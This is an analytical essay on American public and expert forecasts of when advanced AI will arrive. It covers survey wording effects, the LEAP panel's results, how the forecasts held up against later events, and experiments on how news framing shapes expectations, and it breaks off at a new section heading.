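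This result is about extinction, and the effect should be much smaller for AI timelines, because people tend to give AGI a middling probability and there is no natural way to write 60% as "1 in X". It matters more for those who think AGI is very unlikely. Given a slider from 0% to 100%, as in the 2018 YouGov survey, they may choose 5% or 10% to mean "practically never", and researchers then fit a curve through that point as though it were a considered estimate.

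### A vote share that looked like a probability

Experts can also be asked confusing questions, and the people who analyze their answers can misread those questions. LEAP's first survey in 2025 described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The institute initially reported the average expert's answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

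*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made two separate complaints. The first was about the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. Panelists had no way to choose less progress than that, so the scale may have nudged them toward expecting more. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes than the slow scenario, and that some people on the other side thought the slow scenario had already come true. (On programming, at least, the complaint has aged badly, since AI agents now often finish jobs of that length. The robots are another matter.)

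The second complaint, which the post's author added later, was that the survey had asked for a share of votes and the institute had reported a probability. Take a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects the panel to argue about it. She might answer that 23% will vote "rapid" while giving rapid progress no chance at all. More generally, suppose she gives the rapid scenario a probability $p$, and expects a share $h$ of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and a share $l$ to vote "rapid" if it doesn't. The vote share she should expect is

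$$s = p\,h + (1-p)\,l.$$

This equals $p$ if the panel will be unanimous and right ($h = 1$ and $l = 0$), which is unlikely when the scenario is vague.

The same report author defended the method as a way to score and reward forecasts on questions with no clear answer, by comparing them with the panel's later judgment. At first the author also defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided the text said "best matching". After further argument, the institute changed the wording, and by December 2, 2025, its report said that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that rapid progress best describes the state of AI.

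The correction matters for anyone quoting the 23%, but it doesn't undermine LEAP's AGI forecasts from spring 2026. For those, LEAP did ask for a probability, though of the panel's later verdict rather than of AGI itself.

### Three tests of a real belief

Survey researchers have several ways to tell a belief from an answer made up on the spot. A person with a real belief should give much the same answer a few months later, unless something has changed, and compatible answers to the same question in a different format. The belief should also affect some of what the person does.

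Researchers have mostly not applied the first test, Converse's, to lay AI timelines, because it requires interviewing the same people twice. AIMS excludes anyone who took an earlier wave, so it can track the country but not individuals. Even its national trend is uncertain, because the wording of its question about when AI will be sentient changed between 2021 and 2023, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the apparent shift toward earlier dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed their respondents once, and say that the reliability of such guesses still needs study. Dreksler and colleagues, whose database holds about 1,800 questions on AI from 218 studies, name the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the field's main gaps. Researchers could run the test with LEAP, because it goes back to the same panel. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*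 also provides a suitable design. For that study, 1,147 people completed five surveys of forecasting tasks, so that researchers could compare asking for probabilities with asking for values at set probabilities.

If people's errors are random, they largely cancel out in a sample of a thousand, so a poll's average can be informative even when individual answers are unstable. Errors caused by a question's wording are worse because they push many people's answers in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove them.

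Results on the second test are mixed. The extinction estimates failed it badly, and so did the AIMS answers about whether AI can ever be sentient. But AI researchers' answers also shift with the format, and Grace and colleagues saw this in every forecasting question they asked. Researchers have presumably thought about when HLMI will arrive, so inconsistent answers don't prove that a person has no belief about the question. A fair version of the test would check whether the public is less consistent than experts when both get the same pair of formats. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, has a suitable design. It gave respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities, and explained beforehand what a percentage means.

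Some answers are consistent. In AIMS, 20.0% said that AI was already sentient when asked how many years away sentient AI was, and 18.8% said so when asked directly. In the Swedish survey, people who gave an early date for one development tended to give early dates for the others. All fifteen correlations between pairs of dates were positive, and the highest, 0.70, was between human-level AI and superintelligence. Some of this correlation may come from habit, since a person who ticks the second box once may keep ticking it. But it is also what we would expect if people had a general sense of how fast AI is moving and no particular year in mind.

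The Swedish data also limit how many respondents could have been guessing at random on whether AI would ever do all jobs. Half of the guessers would have said yes, and only 28.4% of all respondents did, so at most about 57% could have been guessing, compared with the 70% that Converse's figures imply for a typical policy question. On medical advances, where 17.4% said no, the limit is 35%. These limits assume that guessers choose yes and no equally often, but someone with no opinion may well lean toward "will not".

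The third test is the furthest from being met. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a poll of 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026, found that people who use AI a lot are more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. This links an opinion about AI to behavior, but the opinion is about what AI can do now, and it is unclear which influences the other. To test this for timelines, researchers would need to know whether people who say "2028" choose different training, save differently or contact their representatives more often than people who say "2060".

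Anthis and colleagues would object that this is too strict a test of an attitude. They point out that many people vote for mandatory recycling who never recycled voluntarily, and that expressed views and published polls can affect how others vote. By that argument, a forecast that never changed anyone's career plans could still affect votes. But it would have to stay stable until election day, so it would still need to pass the first test.

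## Whether the public expects advanced AI sooner or later than experts do

Even when Americans make up a date on the spot, as a group they can lean earlier or later than experts, depending on the question. When pollsters ask in general terms when machines will match or surpass humans, the public gives earlier dates than experts do. When LEAP's researchers ask about a specific milestone, such as the length of a programming job that AI can finish, the public usually expects slower progress than experts do. Surveys found both patterns within a few months of each other in 2025 and 2026, so the difference is not simply a change in public opinion over time.

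### The early gap

*High-level machine intelligence* has the fullest early figures. Besides the 2018 YouGov survey, Zhang and Dafoe ran a pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The median answers for the chance of HLMI (or, in the pilot, human-level AI) were:

| Years ahead | 2017 pilot | 2018, all 2,000 respondents | 2018, the 195 with a computing or engineering degree |
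|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 54% | 50% |
| 20 | 62% | 70% | 70% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% | 73% |

The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, while the public gave it slightly more than a 50% chance.

Respondents with a computing or engineering degree gave HLMI a slightly lower chance of arriving by 2028 than other people did, and about the same chance by 2038. For 2068, a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or less, while the most doubtful quarter of people without such a degree put it at 70% or less. The degree therefore seems to go with doubt about whether HLMI will come at all, more than with a later date for it. Even so, their average chance for 2028 was 48%, far above the researchers' figure. A computing degree doesn't make someone a machine learning researcher, but this is evidence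 against the idea that people gave early dates only because they knew nothing about computers.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a narrower gap in a 2018 study that Zhang and Dafoe cite. His median AI expert gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, and his median lay respondent by 2039. The lay respondents were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people are. (The experts' 2061 matches the date from Grace and colleagues by coincidence, since the two surveys had different samples.)

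Experts have since moved a long way toward the public. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' 2023 survey of researchers gave a date of 2047, 13 years earlier than their survey a year before. Superforecasters have moved too. In a 2022 survey described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The median superforecaster's answers in LEAP in spring 2026 work out to about 40% by 2047. The earlier definition of AGI seems to have required some robotics and LEAP's doesn't, so this difference may explain part of the shift.

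### What the polls since 2021 add

YouGov has asked the same question about robots and intelligence about twice a year since January 2021, so its results can show whether the public's views have also changed. *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (Our World in Data, 2026) lists eleven waves up to the end of 2025, each with 1,001 to 1,085 American adults.

Respondents choose the statement they most agree with: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become more intelligent than humans, or they never will. They can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". Because no option includes a date, someone whose forecast moved from 2070 to 2030 would give the same answer both times. The tracker can therefore show changes in whether people expect machines to overtake humans, but not in when they expect it. With about a thousand people in each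 wave, two waves have to differ by four or five points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The best recent evidence on when the public expects advanced AI is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Of these adults, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

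Unlike the AIMS respondents, these respondents were given definitions, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or carrying out a business plan over several years. This definition is fairly close to LEAP's definition of AGI but easier to meet, because LEAP requires the system to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

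The answer options included "never" and "not sure". If the 49% is a share of everyone who answered, the median date among people who gave one is within two years as long as more than 2% chose either of those options. The median LEAP expert's answers in spring 2026 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of the 80% for this century). A share of people is not a probability, but the gap is too large for any reasonable conversion to close.

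The survey text could have pushed people toward early dates. It named famous companies working on expert-level AI and said many researchers believe superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Yet few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, and respondents overall put the two about three years apart. So they didn't just repeat what they had read, although the company names may well have made the technology feel close.

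The public's timelines were also similar in 2023 and 2025. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecasts were two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. In 2025, with different wording, about half the public again said two years and five years. If the questions are comparable, the public's expected dates moved about two years later, while AI improved greatly and experts moved their own forecasts earlier. This would make sense if people say "two years" to mean "soon", in which case their answers reflect a feeling about the pace of AI more than a belief about a particular year.

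### The reverse gap in LEAP

LEAP's surveys, by contrast, suggest that the public expects slower progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys, in 2025, where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more AI progress. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of them, more in 21%, and about the same in the rest. The 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions. Many questions asked about several years and several levels of probability, so a single question can count up to nine times.

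The typical difference is also modest. Murphy and colleagues measure it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert predicts more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, minus the chance of the reverse:

$$\delta = P(E > M) - P(E < M).$$

Across the 68 forecasts, $\delta$ was about 0.16. If ties are rare, this means that an expert predicts more progress than a member of the public in about 58 of 100 random pairings. The public therefore tends to expect slower progress than experts do, but the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily.

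The public and experts differ widely on some questions. The table shows median answers from several LEAP surveys, except for the row on rapid progress, which shows averages. The public expects less than experts do in the first four rows and more in the last two.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
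| Longest software task AI does with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| Share of the panel that will call progress by 2030 "rapid" | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Year three firms with five or fewer staff are worth $10 billion each | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

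The two rows on software tasks come from the April and May 2026 survey and use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute published AGI dates from the same survey for experts and superforecasters, but its summary gives none for the public, so the forecast for the eight-hour task is the closest it has to a public AGI date.

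The public and the experts almost agreed about 2026 and then disagreed by seven years about what would follow. The arithmetic of doubling makes this odd. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, then growing from $h$ hours to $H$ hours takes

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}.$$

The public's median forecast was that AI's time horizon would double from 1.5 hours to 3 hours by the end of 2026, in a little over eight months. At that pace, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 in about 20 months, reaching eight-hour tasks around the end of 2027. But the public forecast eight-hour tasks for 2037, which would mean that after 2026 the time horizon doubles only about once every eight years.

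Experts also expected a slowdown. Their answers imply a doubling about every three years after 2026, while superforecasters' answers imply one about every 20 months. These are medians of separate questions, so no single person necessarily held both views, but the contrast is too large to be a result of averaging. The public's forecasts followed the trend for a few months, and experts' forecasts followed it for somewhat longer.

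An apparent trend like this could mislead if some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty did rise almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The forecasts from 1.5 to 8 hours lie outside it, so Fithian's result gives little reason to expect doublings to become harder between those two lengths.

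LEAP's researchers also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, rates technologies from 5 (a leading brand of windshield wipers) to 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

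Different kinds of experts hardly differ in their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, and found a significant difference in 7.8% of comparisons, not far above the 5% that chance alone would produce. So the gap is between people who follow AI for a living and people who don't, and AI companies' employees don't explain it by raising the expert average. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for the wider US economy, comparing academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

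The groups may differ less about jobs. In LEAP's first survey, experts, superforecasters and the public generally expected no significant loss of blue-collar or service jobs by 2030. But experts expected white-collar employment to grow by only 2% over about six years, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

### Why the direction changes

The makeup of LEAP's public panel is one possible explanation for its later dates. The panel consists largely of people who had already taken part in demanding research projects, with Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school added. People who enjoy long forecasting surveys may be more skeptical than most, in which case an ordinary poll would have found earlier dates.

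The evidence for this is thin. Weighting the panel to match the population barely changed the results. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some members, and these were only weakly related to how much AI progress a person predicted (correlations from −0.2 to 0.27). On driverless cars, drugs, electricity use and mathematics, the less accurate people predicted slightly more progress. A panel with fewer careless forecasters might therefore predict slightly slower progress on those questions than the country as a whole, but not by enough to move a forecast from 2027 to 2037. The stronger evidence against it is that the same panel expected more progress than the experts did on the questions about tiny companies and "rapid" progress, where a general skepticism would also have shown up.

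Faster updating by experts also explains less than it seems to. It accounts for some of the narrowing since 2018 in forecasts of human-level AI, and it widened the gap on the Richter scale. But the public was already well behind experts on that scale when the question was first asked, in the summer of 2025. Experts have moved most on human-level AI, yet they still expect it later than the public does.

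The dates the public gives in polls for advanced AI are much closer to AI companies' dates than experts' dates are, even though many Americans distrust the companies. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Yet half the public in the institute's own survey expected expert-level AI by late 2027, while the heads of the leading companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In LEAP, experts wrote some of the most scathing comments about company forecasts, and one called Anthropic's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud".

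The nature of the question better predicts which group gives the earliest forecast. People can interpret a vague capability such as "expert-level AI" differently, while an eight-hour task done with 80% reliability leaves less room for interpretation. But precision alone doesn't predict which group is earlier. The question about "three firms with five or fewer employees, each worth $10 billion" was very precise, and the public gave the earliest forecast of the three groups. The description of rapid progress was also detailed, including robots that fix the plumbing while they do the dishes.

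The format of the question may matter more, since it can suggest an answer to people who are unsure. On a slider from 0% to 100%, the natural choice for an unsure person is the middle, and the median answer for ten years ahead was 54%. When people divide 100% among three scenarios, the natural choice is 33% each, and the public's 26% for "rapid" was closer to that than the experts' 23% or the superforecasters' 14%. Asked what share of experts would still regard each of seven cognitive limitations of AI as serious in 2030, the public gave median answers between 25% and 35% for all seven, while the experts' answers ranged from 20% to 55%.

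Many of LEAP's other questions, by contrast, gave a present-day figure. Respondents saw that AI could solve 19% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and that generative AI assisted about 2% of American work hours. The public's forecasts for 2030 (50% and 10%) were closer to those figures than the experts' forecasts (75% and 18%). A tendency to stay near whatever number a question provides would therefore make people seem to expect AGI soon but only modest progress on benchmarks.

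This account doesn't explain every result. On the Richter scale, someone who split the probability evenly over the six levels would put 50% on AI being at least a "technology of the century", like electricity. In 2025 the public put 43% there and experts 63%. Perhaps people anchored on today's AI, but one can always find an explanation like that afterward. A direct test would give the same people both the Future of Life Institute's question and LEAP's, or give LEAP's benchmark questions with and without the present-day figure.

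If public expectations create demand for laws, forecasts on general questions probably matter more than forecasts about benchmarks. Voters and candidates talk about AI taking over jobs or outsmarting people, and hardly anyone will ever form a view about 80% time horizons. The relevant public forecast would then be the early one, which lawmakers would not hear from the median expert.

### Checking the forecasts against events

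Some of these forecasts have reached, or nearly reached, their target dates. On May 8, 2026, three days before LEAP's survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Stronger models have appeared since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Models will very likely exceed all three medians by the end of the year.

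All three groups therefore expected near-term progress to be too slow, and the public's longer-range forecast looks worst. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They may not yet do so at the 80% success rate METR's standard requires, so the eight-hour milestone may still be unmet, but a forecast of 2037 is hard to defend. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts also suggests that forecasters have underestimated progress. Murphy and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters who made forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, both significantly underestimated the progress made by 2025.

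LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, conducted between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Respondents gave the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Six of the seven were still open at the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers.

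In November 2026, about fourteen months later, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. The median expert's answers had implied that this would not have an even chance of happening until the later 2030s. One mathematician on the panel had written that the current generation of AI could not do this sort of creative work "at all".

The proof alone has not formally settled the question. The question's rules require the Clay institute to report credibly that AI, or people who testify to substantial AI help, found a solution. If the help is in doubt, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Some forecasters had lowered their forecasts because Clay waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They misread the question, which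 requires only a report of a solution. The 10% forecast for 2027 was therefore partly about Clay's procedures, and the forecasters' opinion of AI's mathematical ability may have been a little higher.

One event cannot show that 10% was the wrong forecast, since things with a 10% chance do happen, but it can be evidence for some forecasters over others. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If the question resolves as yes by the end of 2027, a forecast of 10% scores $(1 - 0.10)^2 = 0.81$. The highest tenth of expert forecasts were 44.5% or more, and a forecast of 44.5% would score 0.31. The proof is therefore good evidence for the highest forecasts over the median. It is almost no evidence about whether experts forecast better than the public, because the two groups had nearly the same median.

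The public probably errs in the opposite direction on human-level AI, expecting it too early. The pooled 2018 forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2026, and machines do not yet beat the median person at almost every economically relevant task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met its standard for an employee. Those were office tasks, where AI is strongest, and HLMI would also have to do most physical work. Events given an even chance often don't happen, so this forecast alone is weak evidence of error. But in 2023 the public surveyed by AIMS also expected AGI by about 2025, and it did not arrive by then on any demanding definition.

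Researchers' dates are harder to judge because 2047 and 2061 are still in the future. Their 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 was a better forecast than the public's early dates, and it would be reasonable even if their later dates prove wrong. The best sign that 2061 was too late is that researchers had moved to an earlier date by 2023.

People who underestimated AI progress on software tasks and mathematics have not necessarily forecast HLMI too late. Among people who follow AI closely, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued for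 timelines of several decades, and Epoch AI's article uses his disagreement with the forecaster Eli Lifland as an example.

The public expects the reverse, with slow progress on benchmarks but early AGI, and events so far have gone against both expectations. The forecasts can next be checked in 2028. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by then, and most of the period covered by the Future of Life Institute's two-year answers will have passed.

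## How news, fiction and company predictions shape expectations

Americans polled about when human-level AI will arrive give dates close to those of AI company leaders and much earlier than those of most experts. Perhaps they are repeating what they have heard. In 2025, Gizmodo reported several of the leaders' forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2030.

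### How a message could become a date

A message can affect a forecast in several ways. Repetition makes a claim feel truer (psychologists call this the illusory truth effect), so someone who keeps hearing that AGI is a few years off may come to believe it without weighing the reasons. Framing emphasizes some aspects of AI over others, so an article about automated diagnosis and one about surveillance can both be accurate but leave readers with different things in mind when a pollster calls. People also think an event is more likely when an example comes easily to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A film can supply a vivid example even if nothing like it has happened. People who can't judge a claim themselves often rely on someone who seems to know, such as a scientist or chief executive quoted in a news story.

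A frame or a film scene usually has no date attached. It changes how likely or how bad advanced AI seems, which isn't the same as when it will come, although surveys can mix the two up. The chance that a person gives to an event within ten years is

$$F(10) = P(\text{ever}) \times P(\text{within ten years} \mid \text{ever}).$$

Suppose a film raises someone's estimate of the chance that machines will ever match humans from 40% to 80%. Both before and after seeing it, she thinks that if this happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen within ten years. The chance she gives it of happening within ten years therefore doubles from 20% to 40%. A pollster would report a shorter timeline, even though her view of the timing hasn't changed.

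### What articles and headlines change

Researchers have tested framing more than any other route. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Some read a mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about better diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets and personalized teaching. Others read an article of similar length on the downsides of AI in the same areas, which warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales, and the table shows the differences from the control group in points.

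| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

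The risks article had about two to three times the effect of the benefits article, and only the risks article changed views on regulation. The published figures for the balance of benefits and risks and for support are identical, which may be a copying error. The experiment shows that a single article can change what people expect AI to do, at least for a few minutes, but it did not measure expectations about timing.

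The comparison with the control group also has a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skip. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. Unless the control group was larger by design, the rule removed more than a third of the people assigned to each article, and the patient readers who remained may differ from the control group in other ways. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other avoids most of this problem because the same rule applied to both. Their ratings of the expected effects of AI differed by 1.2 points.

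Shorter messages have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences describing AI as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the fearful one and 58% with neither. Some people were also shown pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but these made no difference. This is only weak evidence against the availability route, because most people had probably already seen menacing film AIs.

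The effect of messages about AI on support for regulation seems to depend on their subject. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation in a test on 2,142 Americans.

Among these experiments, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to measuring expectations about a timeline. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. In the last two experiments, participants rated how likely various outcomes were "within the next ten years".

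The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Answers to the ten-year question about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, rose by 0.36 points out of ten in the second experiment, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and by 0.07 in the third. The article's main text does not include a coefficient for the headlines' effect on the ten-year likelihood of catastrophe, the measure closest to a timeline. Even that measure could rise because people thought catastrophe more likely overall, without any change in when they expected it.

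A longer and more personal message can have a large effect on people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of identical surveys given before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

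Zaller's model would predict this, because someone who already holds many considerations about AI gives less weight to those heard in one more evening. But the audience chose to come, there was no control group, and people answering straight after a talk may want to show that it persuaded them. The surveys also didn't ask about dates. Menon and Zhang did give people dates, and UC Merced reports that they found beliefs about automation "stubborn".

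### A trial of explanations

A message might also affect expectations by giving people a way to reason about AI. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, to test whether economic literacy changes what people believe about AI and what they want done about it. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos. One explains how technology can substitute for workers and lower demand for their labor, and another explains how it can complement workers and raise their productivity and wages. The control video covers the Coase theorem, an economic result on how private bargaining can settle disputes over harms.

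Half of the participants also see "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. This lets Bottan and Preuss separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having AI in mind. Near the end, half read that AI may raise the returns to capital and that wealthier households own most capital.

The registry entry, last updated on June 18, 2026, contains no results. Its nine primary outcomes include indices of labor market expectations, redistribution and AI regulation, and whether people opt in to upskilling, but none measures when people expect advanced AI to arrive. The trial can show whether people who learn to think of machines as replacements become gloomier about jobs and more favorable to regulation. With about 500 people per video, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations and could miss a smaller one. It can't show whether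 learning to think this way makes people expect AGI sooner, though the labor market index may include items about the near future.

### News readers and science-fiction fans

Outside experiments, researchers compare people who follow the news with people who don't, but the two groups also differ in other ways. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. Among people attentive to news, especially about the political or ethical implications of new technologies, 60.3% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 52.1% of all respondents. Eom and colleagues write that attention "increased" support. But 60.7% of college graduates also supported it, and graduates may well follow such news more closely, so education could explain much of the difference.

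Attention to AI news also tends to go with using AI. In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. If heavy news readers turned out to expect AGI sooner, that expectation might come from using chatbots rather than from the news.

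People's reports of how much they have heard are unreliable as well. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of the same people about four months earlier, and their two answers to that question correlated at 0.56. For the expected impact of AI on the country, the correlation was 0.64. If all of this instability is noise, an observed correlation between the two is smaller than the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.64} \approx 0.6\, r_{\text{true}}.$$

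A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.3. The shrinkage is probably milder than this, because some people will really have changed their minds or heard more between interviews. Still, a weak correlation between news and expectations doesn't prove that news has little influence.

In the December 2025 wave of the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, people who often read digital news were more likely to use AI, and frequent AI users tended to be more confident about it and less worried. Yet people who followed more digital news were more skeptical of AI overall. The researchers suggest that these readers see more misinformation and automated content. The particular media people used made little difference.

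Only one of these surveys tracks both media exposure and forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared waves from 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. People reported significantly more exposure to stories about AI in 2023. The median forecast for sentient AI fell from ten years to five, but the fall was not statistically significant. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis suggest that media coverage and real progress in AI both contributed to the changes in opinion, but two waves are not enough to separate their effects.

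A change in the survey form could also have moved the median. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did. In 2023 the researchers swapped the codes. Someone who believed AI was already sentient but typed 0 by mistake in 2021 would have counted as "never" and been left out of the median. In 2023 the same answer would have counted as the earliest possible date. Enough of these mistakes in 2021 would make the 2023 forecast look earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

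Fiction's influence is harder to study because almost everyone has some exposure to it. When Pew Research Center asked Americans to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society. She told Rob Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that people had been "primed culturally" for AI in a way they never were for smartphones. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the dominant stories about AI come from science-fiction authors and distract people from what the technology can do now. Some of these films name a year, but nobody seems to have revised a forecast because 2001 passed.

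Science fiction fans are not the people most afraid of AI, which suggests that fiction does not mainly spread fear. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that people who watched science fiction and followed technology news were more supportive of AI image generators. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, found that people who thought reality was coming to match science fiction saw slightly more risk in AI, but the belief was more strongly associated with trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Most likely, people who like technology choose both the films and the news. In an earlier survey by Brewer, people who used more technology news were more likely to mention AI as social progress and also more likely to mention it as a Pandora's box, so they seem to pick up the standard hopes and fears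 together.

### Do people believe the company chiefs?

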